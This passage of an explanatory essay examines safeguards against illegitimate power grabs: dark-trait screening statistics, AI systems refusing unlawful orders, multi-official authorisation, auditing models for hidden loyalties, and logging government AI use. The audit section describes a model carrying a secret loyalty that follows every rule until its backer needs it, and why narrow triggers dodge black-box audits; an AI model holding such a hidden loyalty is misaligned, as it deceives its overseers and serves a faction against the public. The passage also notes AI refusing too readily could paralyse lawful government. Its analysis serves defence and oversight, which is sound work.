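| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 people flagged, or about 30 per cent, have extreme dark traits, and the other 95 are false positives. But among the people cleared, about 1.2 per cent have the traits, down from 5 per cent before screening.

Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. If there are ten posts and 865 cleared applicants, society loses little by turning the flagged applicants away, although this is unfair to the 95 who were wrongly flagged. Using the same test to remove an elected president would be much worse, since most positive results would be wrong.

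The test's usefulness also depends on how common extreme dark traits are among applicants. If only 1 per cent had them, fewer than 8 per cent of those flagged would have them. If 24 per cent had them, as in the earlier example after five promotions, about 72 per cent of those flagged would. The test would therefore be more useful near the top of an organisation, where ruthless people have had more chances to get ahead.

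These figures assume that clever manipulators can't fool the test. If sensitivity fell to 30 per cent, the share with extreme dark traits among those cleared would be 3.9 per cent, hardly better than with no test. The US National Research Council gave a similar warning about lie detectors in 2003. In its example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and a test accurate enough to catch eight of them would also flag 1,598 innocent people.

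Even a perfect test for dark traits would pass a fanatic who has none of them. Questions about ideology might catch him, but whoever wrote the questions could also use them to exclude political opponents.

Screening for dark traits may help to keep dangerous people out of power, but a dictator already in power could use the test to exclude others. Soviet authorities misused psychiatric diagnosis in a similar way. In 1964, psychiatrists declared Petro Grigorenko, a general who had criticised the leadership, mentally ill, and the authorities confined him to a psychiatric hospital. Any test for dark traits would therefore need published scoring rules and examiners whom the ruler couldn't appoint.

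### Could AI systems refuse to help?

On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says some commanders refused orders during the crisis, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If governments replace such people with AI systems, those systems will also need to be able to refuse orders.

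Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, which includes refusing to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers its general models, and the company says some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that the constitution is a tool for alignment and not a source of legal liability, so a citizen couldn't sue Anthropic merely for departing from it.

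One proposal goes further by requiring government AI systems to follow the law even when an official tells them to break it. This is difficult when the law's application is disputed. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in some circumstances, and the Constitutional Court did not rule that Yoon had acted unlawfully until four months after his declaration. An AI system would have had to decide that night. If it refused too readily, it could paralyse a lawful government in an emergency.

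Forethought notes that American rules on autonomous weapons rest on a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the armed forces. Forethought would like Congress to consider limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, and software that stops weapons working outside an approved area. Supporters could add such rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. A public dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department has drawn lawmakers' attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

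Another option is to require several people to authorise an operation. If a plotter has a 30 per cent chance of winning over any one official, his chance of winning over three independent officials is:

0.3³ = 0.027

That is less than 3 per cent. But if he appoints all three, they are no longer independent, and he may succeed almost every time.

The same difficulty applies to an AI system's refusals, because whoever can retrain the system can remove them. Retraining takes time and needs other people's help, which gives the helpers a chance to raise a warning, but only if they have someone safe to tell. Forethought therefore wants better protection for whistleblowers in national security, including the right to speak to Congress.

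### Could auditors find a hidden loyalty?

A system with a secret loyalty might follow every rule until whoever it served needed its help. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) warns that auditors can miss such loyalties when they can only question a model and read its answers. Auditors can also raise false alarms, since ordinary models sometimes give loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts.

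A narrow loyalty is hard to find. If it appears for only one prompt in a million, auditors who try 10,000 random prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of triggering it. They could improve their chances by examining the training data, the model's internal workings and the records of who changed it, but a company head who had planted the loyalty would have good reason to deny them access to all three.

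Auditors also need to know how officials use a system after it passes an audit. AI companies often can't tell them, because government contracts commonly forbid the companies to keep any data. Forethought suggests that agencies log all their use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records. Other AI systems could search the logs for suspicious behaviour and alert a court or a congressional committee.

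A president could order officials to stop the logging. If the logs went straight to a court, though, the judges would notice when they stopped and would know that he had something to hide, even if they didn't know what it was. He could still send false logs, so the court would also need its own inspectors.

### Should courts and the opposition have the same tools?

Neither judges with a few clerks nor a committee of lawmakers could check millions of AI decisions. Forethought wants to give judges and lawmakers training, technical staff and their own AI tools. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent technical advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

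At present, the advantage is moving toward the government. Forethought says a recent executive order will give at least some parts of the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a 30-day lead means access to models that can complete tasks about 19 per cent longer. A month of exclusive access to a new hacking tool could still be enough to break into an opponent's computers.

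Giving the opposition equal access would reduce that advantage, but every extra user of a hacking tool might misuse or leak it. A reasonable compromise is to widely share the tools that find and repair weaknesses, and to let several rival institutions use the dangerous ones under supervision. Forethought concedes that safeguards may slow a government's adoption of AI, which matters if a hostile country is moving faster.

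The institutions would also need budgets and suppliers separate from the president's. Otherwise, he could cut off a court's AI system as soon as it found evidence against him. These protections would let judges continue an investigation the president wanted to stop, but they would do little good if his allies had already chosen the judges, as happened in Venezuela.
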